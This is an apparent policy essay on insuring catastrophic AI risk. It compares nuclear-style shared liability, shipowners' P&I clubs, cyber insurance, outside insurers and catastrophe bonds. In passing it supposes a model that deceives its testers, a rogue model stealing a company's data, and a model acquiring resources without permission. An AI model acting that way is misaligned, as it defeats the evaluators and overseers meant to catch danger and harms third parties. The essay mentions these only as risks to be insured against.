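| Formula | An equal charge for each large reactor | Shares based on estimated riskiness |
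| Fault | Victims need not prove it after a severe release | Ordinary liability law decides |

The largest practical difference is that the nuclear scheme caps what each owner owes. If the damages were $100 billion, that scheme would raise about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor and leave nearly $84 billion to Congress. Friedman's would make the industry pay the full $100 billion, provided the other developers had the money. But a nuclear owner knows the most it can owe and can arrange a guarantee for that amount. E could not arrange a guarantee for an unlimited share of a rival's disaster, and its lenders and investors would probably treat the charge as a serious risk.

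The triggers also affect who loses most. A nuclear operator can remain financially healthy while its competitors help pay for its accident, but under Friedman's insolvency rule, the responsible developer would lose everything before the others paid anything. That is better for deterrence, though it could delay payment while courts determined how much the developer could pay. Friedman's scheme could also supplement commercial insurance, if insurers offered enough, and the others would then pay only after that insurance had also run out.

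A court has to find a developer liable before there are any damages to share, and Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely did so. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, has written a model bill that would make developers strictly liable. It argues, in part, that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence about a model's design and training.

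Shared residual liability would make this problem worse under negligence law. A court would compare A's conduct with its rivals' usual practice, and in the example those rivals would have $60 billion at stake, so they would be tempted to say that A had done nothing unusual. Strict liability would remove most of that temptation, as the waiver of defences does for severe nuclear accidents.

Even then, victims would have to show that the model caused the harm. A post on the blog aashishreddy notes that this is harder for AI than for a reactor. If a model helps a terrorist with one of several steps towards a pathogen, the developer's link to the deaths is much less direct than a damaged reactor's link to the radiation outside it. The post suggests that the law might have to presume causation in some cases and require developers to keep records so that investigators can trace what happened.

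A rule that channelled liability to the developer would also help. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that build on their models. If a court held one of those companies liable instead of the developer, the other developers might owe nothing, even if that company could pay very little.

### Other proposals that borrow from nuclear law

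Trout drew on the nuclear precedent in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) before proposing the developers' mutual. The paper proposed making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could hold only the developer liable, and the law would cap what it owed and require it to carry insurance. Trout gave $200 billion as an example of a high enough cap and thought a much higher one would mainly make developers do less.

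Trout proposed that developers pay premiums beforehand and insurers cover the loss, not that every developer be charged afterward. The paper mentions a mutual as one way to stop insurers from overcharging. A mutual might charge its members additional premiums after a loss, depending on its rules.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover risks too large for any insurer. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the run's estimated risk. These payments would also come before any loss, which is an advantage for the worst disasters because there might be nobody left to pay afterward.

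*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson 2025) also proposes a scheme similar to Price-Anderson. Its examples include medical software and self-driving cars, so its scope extends well beyond frontier developers. The abstract mentions a pricing model and government oversight but not a charge on the industry after a loss. The comparison with Price-Anderson doesn't show whether the scheme would include one, because Price-Anderson relied on the government's money under the 1957 Act and on the operators' money under the 1975 amendments.

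Under Gregory Allen's proposal for CSIS, each developer would cover the first part of a loss privately. The industry would fund the next layer through retrospective premiums, charged to every developer after one fails, and the federal government would pay above that. Allen takes his suggested amounts, about $500 million for the private layer and the low tens of billions for the industry's, from the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. If the industry's layer were $20 billion, five developers sharing it equally would owe up to $4 billion each. In a $100 billion disaster, the government would pay the remaining $79.5 billion.

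Allen describes the federal government as standing behind both layers of Price-Anderson, which was true of the first version. For a large reactor today, the government has promised only that Congress will consider what to do. So a guaranteed federal layer for AI would be more generous to developers than current nuclear law is to reactor owners, and would weaken the incentives the industry's layer is supposed to create. Allen tries to limit this by making federal money available only after the industry's own has run out. For the same reason, Allen rejects the federal terrorism insurance programme as a model, citing Trout and colleagues' criticism that it works as a subsidy.

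Allen would prepare the scheme now but delay putting it into effect. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, because without data on losses Congress could not sensibly decide how large each layer should be. The law would also have to define in advance what kind of model failure counted, how large the losses had to be, and which official would certify the event. Allen cites as a warning the lawsuit between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024.

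According to Allen, a backstop that was never triggered would cost nothing, which is roughly right for taxpayers. Developers, however, would have some costs from the start if they had to guarantee their retrospective premiums as nuclear owners do. Banks charge for letters of credit, and money in escrow cannot be spent on new data centres.

### Do careful developers pay for careless ones?

In the example of shared residual liability, E has the lowest risk score and did nothing to cause A's disaster, yet it owes $6 billion. Nuclear owners face a similar unfairness, but the law caps their liability for their own accidents in return. Friedman's outline offers developers no such cap. E might reasonably oppose shared liability, especially if A never let it see how A's models were tested.

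But if E does not pay, the victims bear that $6 billion, and they are even less to blame than E and had less chance to prevent the disaster. E understands the technology and could have pressed for common safety standards. So the unfairness to E is a reason to keep its share small, and perhaps to cap it, but not a convincing reason to leave victims unpaid.

A more serious problem is that the formula may not account for how careful E is. Computing power, parameters and revenue all measure size. If D and E had the same amount of each, they would owe the same share, even if E spent $1 billion a year on testing and security and D spent almost nothing. E could owe more than D if the formula counted all computing power, including what E uses for safety tests.

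Trout made a similar criticism of the fees that the government once charged nuclear operators to indemnify them. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave an operator no reason to take more care once it had chosen the plant's size. Today's retrospective premium does not depend on an operator's precautions either. Congress has adjusted it only for plants made up of several small reactors, which count as one reactor if they meet certain size limits. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

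Regulators can measure potential harm a little better than this. The NRC bases the insurance a smaller reactor must carry on the reactor's power, and requires up to twice as much if many people live nearby. A reactor producing 50 megawatts of heat would need about $9.3 million of cover in a remote area and $18.5 million in a densely populated one. A formula for AI could similarly include how many people used a model, or whether it helped to run hospitals and power grids. It still wouldn't measure how hard the developer had worked to prevent an accident.

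Friedman's argument about how quickly regulation goes out of date gives another reason to distrust a formula based on parameters. Friedman imagines a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a fixed number of parameters. New designs might escape the rule by reaching dangerous abilities at smaller sizes. A developer could likewise reduce its share of a charge based on parameters by making its models smaller without making them any safer.

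Size is still relevant to risk. A flaw in a widely used model can hurt more people, and developers generally use more computing power to make models more capable. But Friedman wants the formula to reward a developer for reducing the danger at its current size, and charging for size would not do that.

If each developer's charge depended on its precautions, somebody would have to grade those precautions. The grades could come from reviews proposed in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026. As CSIS describes it, developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed organisation to review their safety measures every six months. A regulator could turn those reviews into risk scores. Gabriel Weil, a critic of this kind of review, warns that developers who choose and pay their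 reviewers will look for lenient ones. Allen replies that the reviewers would need a public licence, and that some state bills would forbid their staff to work for the companies they review or own shares in them. Reviewers would face much more pressure if a developer's share of a $60 billion bill also depended on their findings.

Trout's plan for government cover suggests another method. The government would regularly ask experts how likely various disasters were, and pay them more for answers that turned out to be more common than the other respondents had predicted. Under certain assumptions, experts would do best by answering honestly. Developers would still have a reason to understate their own risks, so Trout would exclude a developer's answers when calculating its own fee and ensure that most respondents were independent. Those precautions would matter even more for shared residual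 liability, because a developer that persuaded the government its rivals were dangerous would reduce its own share of the bill. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing, and even this fee would depend partly on computing power.

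## Pools modelled on shipowners' P&I clubs

Unlike reactor owners, who must by law share the cost of an accident, shipowners began doing so by choice in 1855. They did this through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutuals that insure them against claims by third parties. Twelve of these clubs cooperate as the International Group of P&I Clubs and cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes similar pools for businesses that sell or use AI agents.

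### How the clubs began

In the 18th century, before P&I clubs existed, shipowners in ports outside London formed mutual hull clubs, which shared the cost of damage to members' own ships. According to Gard's *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, a history by the largest of today's clubs, careful owners found they were subsidising careless ones and left for Lloyd's of London, where underwriters priced each ship separately. The hull clubs kept the ships that Lloyd's underwriters did not want, and declined.

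Changes in liability law revived the idea. An English court decision in 1836 showed that damages for a collision could easily bankrupt a shipowner. Insurers began to cover three-quarters of that liability and left the owner with the rest, presumably to encourage care. The Fatal Accidents Act of 1846 then allowed families to sue when someone's wrongdoing killed a relative. In 1855 the managers of several hull clubs founded the Shipowners' Mutual Protection Society, now called Britannia, to cover deaths, injuries and the remaining quarter of collision liability. A second club opened the same year in the West Country with 221 ships, according to the Shipowners' Club's *Our history*. Cover for lost cargo followed in 1874, after a court made the owners of a sunken ship pay for all its cargo.

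The clubs now also cover pollution, wreck removal and damage to fixed objects such as piers and bridges. They pay only for risks listed in their rules, which are limited to those most members regularly run. A member that accepts unusually dangerous contract terms, or hands over cargo without the proper documents, normally bears the loss alone. The directors, who are also members, can choose to pay for unlisted losses that fall broadly within the club's purpose.

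### How the clubs pay a claim

A member first pays its club an estimated total call, the clubs' name for the year's premium. If claims exceed what the club has collected, it can draw on its reserves or charge members a supplementary call. Some clubs used to keep small reserves and rely on supplementary calls, but solvency rules in Europe and elsewhere have made most of them hold more capital in advance since 2016. An AI mutual would probably face similar rules, so it could not rely mainly on members' promises to pay later.

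Clubs and their reinsurers pay large claims in layers, which the UK P&I Club (2025) sets out for the policy year that began in February 2026. The member's own club pays the first $10 million, and all twelve clubs share the next $90 million. The clubs jointly buy commercial reinsurance for the next $2.25 billion. Anything above $2.35 billion is an overspill claim, which the clubs again share, but they have bought reinsurance for the first $1 billion of it. The clubs must fund any amount above $3.35 billion themselves, from reserves or through an overspill call on their members.

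The clubs split their $90 million unequally. According to the American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations*, a club's share of the first $40 million depends on its tonnage, premiums and claims record. For the remaining $50 million, the club that brings the claim pays 7.5%, or $3.75 million, and the clubs divide the rest by tonnage. A club with a bad claims record therefore pays somewhat more, but still far less than it would alone.

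Gard's *Premiums and Calls* explains that members once had unlimited liability for overspill calls. The clubs later decided to cap this liability at a percentage of the limit that a shipowner can claim for property damage under a 1976 treaty. The UK P&I Club's *Possible Limit on Club Cover* (1995) describes a proposal for 20%, and the cap today is 2.5%. If a ship's limit under the treaty were $16 million, its owner would owe at most $400,000 for that ship. The American Club estimates that the whole system could raise at most about $8 billion for one claim, and Afroze puts the figure at about $9 billion. The member that caused the loss owes anything beyond that. Shipowners refused unlimited liability for one another's disasters even though they had a whole industry to share the cost, so it is hard to imagine a handful of AI developers accepting the uncapped charge that Friedman proposes.

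Collecting an overspill call could also be difficult. If the club that brings the claim collects only 80% of its own share, the other clubs only have to pay 80% of theirs, according to Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse*.

### The Dali

On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. Federal investigators traced the blackout to a loose wire and concluded that the disaster was entirely preventable, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). The ship's owner and manager invoked an 1851 American law to try to limit their liability to $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. They settled the largest claims before any trial on that limit. Kunzelman (2026) reports in *After Multiple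 Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse* that a judge then postponed the trial.

Maryland received $2.25 billion. The bridge's property insurer received $350 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Insurer Pays Out $350M to Dali's Owner/Operator Before Trial Starts*, and the federal government about $102 million for reopening the port. Rosanes (2026), in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, puts the expected cost of the whole claim at more than $2.8 billion. The previous record was $1.4 billion, for the cruise ship Costa Concordia, which ran aground in 2012.

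Outside reinsurance was slightly smaller in the year of the accident. The clubs also jointly own a reinsurer, Hydra. Under the layers in the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance contract (GXL) structure for 2024/25* (2023), a claim of exactly $2.8 billion would be divided as follows.

| Part of the claim | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | $10 million | Britannia, the Dali's club |
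| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | All the clubs, partly through Hydra |
| $100 million to $2.1 billion | $2 billion | Hydra pays up to $107.1 million, and outside reinsurers pay the rest |
| $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion | $700 million | Outside reinsurers, under the overspill cover |

The clubs and Hydra would together pay at most about $207 million, or 7% of the claim. Shipowners have therefore handled their largest ever loss mainly by buying reinsurance together rather than by paying for one another. The International Group has about 80 reinsurers, according to Clark Hill's *Maritime and Reinsurance Law and the Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (2024). An AI mutual that could not find reinsurers would be much weaker than a P&I club, even if it copied all of the club's rules.

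The clubs also depend on their reinsurers to pay claims. One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million of the overspill cover, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed to pay. They could afford to because they hold $6.8 billion in reserves, which also earn investment income. In 2025–26 the clubs lost about $250 million on insurance but gained $1.1 billion on investments, according to Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026). A new AI pool would not have comparable reserves or investment income for years.

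No club has yet had to levy an overspill call for the Dali, because about $300 million of the overspill cover remains. Gallagher expects the claim to grow. If it reached $3.3 billion, the clubs would have to cover $200 million themselves, about 3% of their reserves. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that a federal judge has dismissed most of the claims for purely economic losses, which reduces one source of further growth. But the Dali may not be the only claim of this size. According to Marsh's *Loss of the X-Press Pearl*, a Sri Lankan court judgment suggests that claims over that container ship, which burned and sank off Colombo in 2021, could exceed $3.1 billion.

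Owners of container ships, including ships that had nothing to do with Baltimore, will pay part of the cost later through higher reinsurance charges. For 2026–27 the clubs raised the charge on container ships by 15%, citing recent losses, and reduced it or left it unchanged for other types. The charge for a container ship of 100,000 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) is now about $102,000 a year. Lockton advises owners to budget for a further rise of 15% to 20% in 2027.

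### How the clubs control risk

Mutuals are still exposed to moral hazard. An owner in a club with hundreds of ships bears only a tiny part of its own claim, and the clubs take several precautions against careless members. Afroze is too optimistic in suggesting that a mutual avoids the problem because everyone pays when one member has a large loss.

P&I clubs inspect older ships before insuring them. West P&I's *Condition surveys* requires this for ships aged ten or more. Steamship Mutual's *Condition Surveys and Risk Management* gives the club's usual threshold as ten years for tankers and passenger ships and twelve for others. The club uses independent surveyors, who examine how the crew runs the ship as well as its physical condition. Clubs can also survey a ship after it has joined. Britannia P&I Club's *P&I (CLASS 3)* rules allow the managers to demand a survey at any time. West's members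 must report any accident and any detention by port inspectors, and either can lead to a new survey.

Members also pay a deductible on their claims. For 2026–27 NorthStandard, another of the twelve clubs, raised its deductibles below $30,000 by at least $1,000 and its premiums by 5% generally, with larger premium increases for members with bad claims records. An owner facing a large increase might move to a cheaper club, so the clubs have agreed to limit how far they undercut one another for a ship that moves. European competition authorities have scrutinised this agreement since the 1980s. According to Gard, a club that breaks it may lose the other clubs' contributions to claims from the ships involved.

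An owner can leave the International Group for a commercial insurer that charges a fixed premium. The Shipowners' Club notes that owners who leave often cite their exposure to calls. Departing members remain liable for overspill calls on earlier accidents, and a club can demand security for those calls.

The most severe penalty is to cancel a member's cover. Several treaties require shipowners to prove they are insured, and governments accept club certificates, known as blue cards, as proof. An owner without cover has to find another acceptable insurer or stop trading where the treaties apply. Trout's mandate would give a developers' mutual similar power, but an expelled member would have no other mutual to join.

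None of this prevented the Dali accident. A surveyor can notice a corroded hull or a badly trained crew more easily than one loose wire. AI systems will probably be even harder to survey, because a developer can change a model, or a customer can give an agent new tools, the day after an inspection.

### Afroze's pools for AI agents

Afroze works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Widener University's Delaware Law School. The proposal would create separate pools for three sectors:

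- finance, including trading, credit decisions and fraud detection
- healthcare, including diagnosis, treatment recommendations and administration
- human resources, including hiring, performance reviews and managing staff.

Both AI vendors and the organisations that deploy their systems would be members. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year for a deployer or 100,000 credit applications a year for a vendor. Otherwise, Afroze argues, the riskiest firms would join and the careful ones would stay out. The old hull clubs support this argument, since they declined when careful owners left. Afroze would still start with voluntary pools, perhaps in finance, and phase in the requirement over several years. Careful firms could stay out of these early pools, although Afroze would offer early members lower contributions.

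Members would pay more if their systems affected more people and less if they took better precautions. To qualify for basic cover, a member might need written testing procedures, human review of important decisions and a system for reporting incidents. Members that added outside audits and continuous monitoring would pay lower contributions. The pool would publish its formula so that members could see how much each improvement would save them, and it could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed a problem. Charging less for better precautions deals with the objection that Friedman's formula mostly measures a developer's size. But somebody would still have to check that an audit or a human reviewer made the system safer, because a tired employee who approves every recommendation would satisfy a rule that requires human review.

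Victims would claim directly from the pool, without having to prove fault or work out whether the vendor or the deployer was responsible. The pool would pay for lost wages, medical costs and other economic harm, and for invasions of privacy, damaged reputations and lost opportunities. It could set payments by a fixed schedule. For example, someone rejected by a discriminatory hiring system might receive a sum based on the seniority of the job and the jurisdiction, plus any further losses they could show. The pool would then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or broken its rules.

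P&I clubs pay what a member legally owes, while Afroze's pools would pay first and determine who was responsible afterwards. Victims would be paid sooner, but the effect on safety would depend on how often the pool pursued its own members. An elected board of vendors and deployers would oversee the managers who made those decisions, and might prefer to be lenient.

Afroze proposes splitting large claims into layers, as the clubs do. A pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim on its own, the three pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would pay anything above $500 million. The pools might also own a reinsurer, as the clubs own Hydra.

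### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

P&I clubs insure many ships and have plenty of past claims to learn from. In 2025–26 the clubs' shared losses were just over $300 million, a below-average total, and each club also paid the claims that were too small to share. A club can use this record to estimate next year's premiums and identify members that need an inspection. A pool for deployers of AI agents could also have many members and claims. Many businesses already use AI for hiring, lending and medical administration, and their mistakes often cost millions of dollars rather than billions. SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening software, agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a housing discrimination case. Frontier developers, however, are too few to spread a large loss as shipowners do, and they have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

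Ships also tend to have accidents separately. The Dali's loose wire did not cause other ships to lose power. The clubs' reinsurers are much more cautious about risks that could affect many ships at once. For most risks, they pay each claim up to the full limit, however many claims there are. For malicious cyberattacks and pandemics, they cap their total payments in a year on the part of each claim above $750 million. The cap is $1.6 billion for each of the two risks, and the clubs share any excess among themselves. Even with shipping's long claims record, reinsurers limit their exposure to the kind of loss that most resembles a widespread AI failure.

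Afroze compares AI failures to the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when faulty software that did not involve AI caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. The incident shows that software, like ships, can cause very large losses. Unlike a shipping accident, however, this one error disrupted hospitals, banks and many other businesses at once. A defect in a widely used AI model could likewise cause losses in all three of Afroze's pools.

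If a faulty model caused $400 million of losses in the healthcare pool alone, that pool would pay the first $50 million and a third of the other $350 million, or about $167 million. The other two pools would contribute about $117 million each. But if the same model caused $400 million of losses in every pool, each would pay $400 million, the same as if they had no sharing agreement. Deployers' losses are therefore independent only when their mistakes are local, such as a hospital connecting an agent to the wrong records. It is also doubtful that frontier developers' losses are independent, because their similar tests could miss the same weakness in several models.

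Treaties give shipowners another advantage. For oil pollution and some other harms, a treaty makes the owner strictly liable up to a maximum, requires insurance for that amount, and lets victims claim directly from the insurer, which therefore knows the most it can owe. Gard warns that the clubs might reconsider guaranteeing these payments if governments made the limits easier to break. Limits like these can make a large difference to what an owner owes. The Dali's owner tried to cap its liability at $43.7 million, and the expected claim is more than 60 times that amount. Insurance can also affect how much a claimant accepts. Maryland considered the available cover before it settled.

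Deployers of AI agents have some of this certainty. Courts already decide cases about discrimination and medical negligence, and a statute could make Afroze's schedule of payments binding. No treaty or comparable statute caps frontier developers' liability, and it is often unclear whether they would be liable at all for what someone else did with a model.

The clubs' refusal to cover unusual risks is the hardest part to adapt. Shipowners share losses from the dangers they all face at sea, but exclude losses that arise when one member takes a risk the others would have refused. A mutual of frontier developers that followed this principle would not cover a catastrophe caused by a model that most members had considered too dangerous to release. That would be fair to the other members, but it would leave victims without cover in one of the cases where they would need it most. Trout's mandate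 would prevent the mutual from writing such an exclusion, so the other developers would have to pay for the losses.

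## The case for outside insurers, investors or the state instead

In a developers' pool, rivals would pay for one another's disasters and judge one another's safety. Some critics would give one or both of those jobs to insurance companies, investors or public officials. Others doubt that any insurer could make AI developers much safer.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base their doubts in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* on the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses such as data breaches and ransomware. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help that market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then offer discounts to firms that adopted them, much as people fit sprinklers to get fire insurance. Insurers could also update their policies every year,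 while a single regulation can take years to pass.

The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it did little for security. Firms hid many incidents, which left insurers with poor data, and that data soon went out of date because attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose sharply without warning, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell a secure firm from an insecure one. Most relied on long questionnaires. A firm could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, or that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had overlooked some old accounts. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a firm that spent more on security saved little or nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, blame this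 partly on competition. Brokers and customers wanted light assessments, and an insurer that insisted on thorough ones risked losing business.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a company's software, the company and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Experts also agree on little about how to make these systems safe, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They make an exception for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may become common enough for insurers to predict. A catastrophe at a frontier developer would also be visible, but insurers would have to cover that risk without the few hundred past cases they need to model it.

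### Can a crude premium still help?

Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price one developer's technology, but thinks even a crude premium could do some good. The argument depends on the difference between how carefully a firm acts and how much it does. A motorist, for example, can reduce accidents by driving better or by driving less. Suppose an insurer charged developers $1 a year for each user and ignored their safety work. A developer that grew from 100 million users to 200 million would owe another $100 million. This would give it a reason to expand more slowly, though no new reason to test its models. Trout values slower expansion because competition probably leads developers to release models too quickly and too widely.

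The small size of the premium weakens this argument. Even $160 million a year, a plausible price for the $2 billion policy in Trout's mandate, would hardly slow a developer as valuable as Anthropic. Crude pricing could restrain the largest developers only if the cover or the rate were many times higher.

Trout also notes that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017 insurers paid out 32.4% of their cyber premiums, below the usual target of 40% to 60%, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. The share paid out rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to its earlier level. Schwarcz and Wolff see the surge as proof that insurers did not understand ransomware. Trout blames the sudden shift to remote work during the pandemic, which exposed firms to attack. Both could be right, since insurers did not foresee that a pandemic would bring a wave of cyberattacks.

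This fits Trout's finding that insurers price known dangers fairly well but suffer badly from ones they never considered. Until the September 11 attacks in 2001, they usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Insurers have considered the possibility of AI catastrophes, but one could still occur in a form they haven't considered.

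However, the profits do little to rebut Schwarcz and Wolff, who accept that crude measures may keep insurers solvent but complain that customers become no safer. Trout acknowledges that the figures show little about whether insurers price individual customers accurately, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped to keep claims down.

Conditions of cover are a better answer, because an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. According to Trout, cyber insurers have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires. An AI insurer could similarly pay experts to attack a developer's models throughout the year. But it would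 still have to decide which safeguards to require, and Schwarcz and Wolff's objection still applies to that decision. Multi-factor authentication was a known remedy for a familiar problem, whereas nobody has an equally simple remedy for a model that deceives its testers.

There is some evidence from the nuclear industry that an insurer can price an individual customer's precautions. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each plant and adds a surcharge based on an engineering rating. These ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The insurer also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so an owner who objects to an inspection cannot move that cover to a more lenient competitor. It therefore avoids the commercial pressure that Schwarcz and Wolff blame for light assessments in cyber insurance.

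A developers' mutual with compulsory membership would have the same advantage, and so would a joint underwriting association such as American Nuclear Insurers. The example supports using one specialised insurer instead of several competing ones, but it doesn't show that rival developers should own it. To support that kind of ownership, Trout relies on research into mutuals in other industries. Those mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety.

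### Developers who choose their own checkers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that outside insurers judge the developers. The article mainly criticises the FRONTIER Act, a bill that House members introduced in July 2026 to succeed the Great American AI Act. Like that draft, the bill would have developers hire their own licensed reviewers. Weil compares these reviewers to the agencies that rated securities before the 2008 financial crisis, which had an incentive to be generous because the issuers chose and paid them. The government could revoke a lenient reviewer's licence, but Weil argues that a government with enough expertise to recognise leniency would need private reviewers much less.

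Supporters of private auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and charges their manufacturers. Weil thinks its history supports insurance instead. Fire insurers backed the laboratory in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but the people a faulty product would hurt are usually their customers, who therefore want honest results. But an AI disaster may hurt victims who never bought anything from the developer, such as a company that loses its data to a rogue model.

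Weil would therefore make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would have reason to price the risk accurately, since they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose customers if they charged too much. They would reassess a developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. They would charge more when the evidence was unclear, so a developer could reduce its premium by showing evaluators more. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge whether a model is safe.

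Competition disciplines insurers less when losses are rare. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, its insurer has about a 90% chance of paying nothing for ten years. An insurer that charged half the proper price would probably look successful for a decade and take customers from careful competitors. Trout expects such undercharging in a new market. A developer could then shop for a lenient insurer, as it might for a lenient auditor.

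A mutual passes one part of Weil's test, because it would lose its own money if it underestimated a member's risk. If the law made cover compulsory and banned captive insurers, a reckless developer could not choose a different checker, and its rivals could outvote it. But the developers as a group would still choose the people who check them. They would have good reason to be strict with one careless member, but less reason to adopt a rule that cost them all money.

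Suppose a new safety test would cost five developers $50 million a year each, or $250 million in total, and would cut the yearly chance that one of them causes a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The test would be worth $1 billion a year to society, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit would save only $20 million a year in expected claims. This is true of both mutual and stock insurers, so neither could justify the test by its own savings.

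But the members of a mutual have more to lose than its funds. The developer responsible would also lose its full $40 billion, so the test would save the five another $400 million a year on average. They should vote for the test if they believed these odds, but would vote against it if they thought the danger was a tenth as large. For the worst disasters, a mutual might therefore be stricter than an outside insurer if its members were realistic, but no better if they were as optimistic as Trout suspects.

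Weil accepts that outside insurers have a similar weakness, because once a catastrophe's losses exceed their capital, they have no more at stake than a hired auditor. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme dangers. A law could impose the same rules on a mutual. Weil supports shared residual liability for losses too large to insure, so the objection is to letting rivals run the insurer that pays first, not to making them pay.

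A joint underwriting association would satisfy Weil's test better than a mutual. Insurance companies would put up the money, and the developers couldn't choose another insurer. Trout prefers the mutual partly because it could borrow the developers' engineers, but Weil expects insurers to hire specialists or pay outside firms to evaluate the models. If insurers can do that, the mutual loses one of its main advantages.

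### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could also bypass insurance companies by issuing catastrophe bonds, as Reti and Weil propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors already take on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying such bonds. The likely buyers of the AI bonds are hedge funds and other institutions that specialise in unusual risks.

The investors would put their money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, called the coupon. If no disaster occurred before the bond expired, the investors would get their money back. If one did, the entity would release some or all of it to pay for the damage. Unlike a call or a retrospective premium, this money would be set aside before any disaster.

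The bond's terms must define what counts as a disaster, and Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers:

- A court's award of damages would be accurate, but victims and investors might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would bring faster payment. But a model might do that harmlessly, or cause a catastrophe in a way the bond did not mention.
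- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame. But a developer's own carelessness would then have less effect on whether its bond paid out, a weakness this trigger shares with a pool.

They suggest combining the first two. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it.

Reti and Weil estimate the coupon from the average yearly loss investors should expect, which they put at 2% of the money invested. Buyers of catastrophe bonds usually want an extra return of two to five times the expected loss, and more for poorly understood risks. Reti and Weil assume four to six times, or 8% to 12%, so the whole coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

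Even the top of that range is a quarter of the coverage Trout wants a single developer to carry. Reti and Weil call it a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That would still be at most half of the $10 billion that five developers would need under Trout's mandate. The rate is also higher than the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout.

The bonds' main attraction for safety is a public price that could reveal how dangerous investors think a developer is. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a new Catastrophic Risk Index, for which independent assessors would grade its safety practices. Investors could then compare the grades with the returns on different developers' bonds. If two bonds had the same terms but one developer had to pay 14% and the other 10%, the public would learn that investors think the first developer is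 more dangerous, which no private insurance policy would reveal.

But a single price could mislead about the size of the risk. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 2% a year if investors want an extra return of five times that loss, and 4% if they want only twice the loss. Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally refuse because they had no idea how large the risk was.

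Investors may well know too little about AI risk. They have long records of past hurricanes, but for AI they would depend on an index that nobody has built. Reti and Weil answer that developers would have to publish measures of risk and submit to audits before anyone would buy the bonds. The index could draw on existing tests by groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and the first bonds could be small. This is a sensible way to begin, but it leaves assessors with the hardest part, which is telling a safe developer from a dangerous one. If they cannot do that, bond investors will be no better informed than the cyber insurers who use questionnaires.

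An AI disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so the many large funds that own those shares could lose money on them and on the bonds at the same time. Hurricanes, by contrast, rarely move the stock market. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, as Reti and Weil suggest, but this would add to their costs. The bonds might work best as a supplement to a mutual, which could issue them to cover losses that reinsurers refused to cover.

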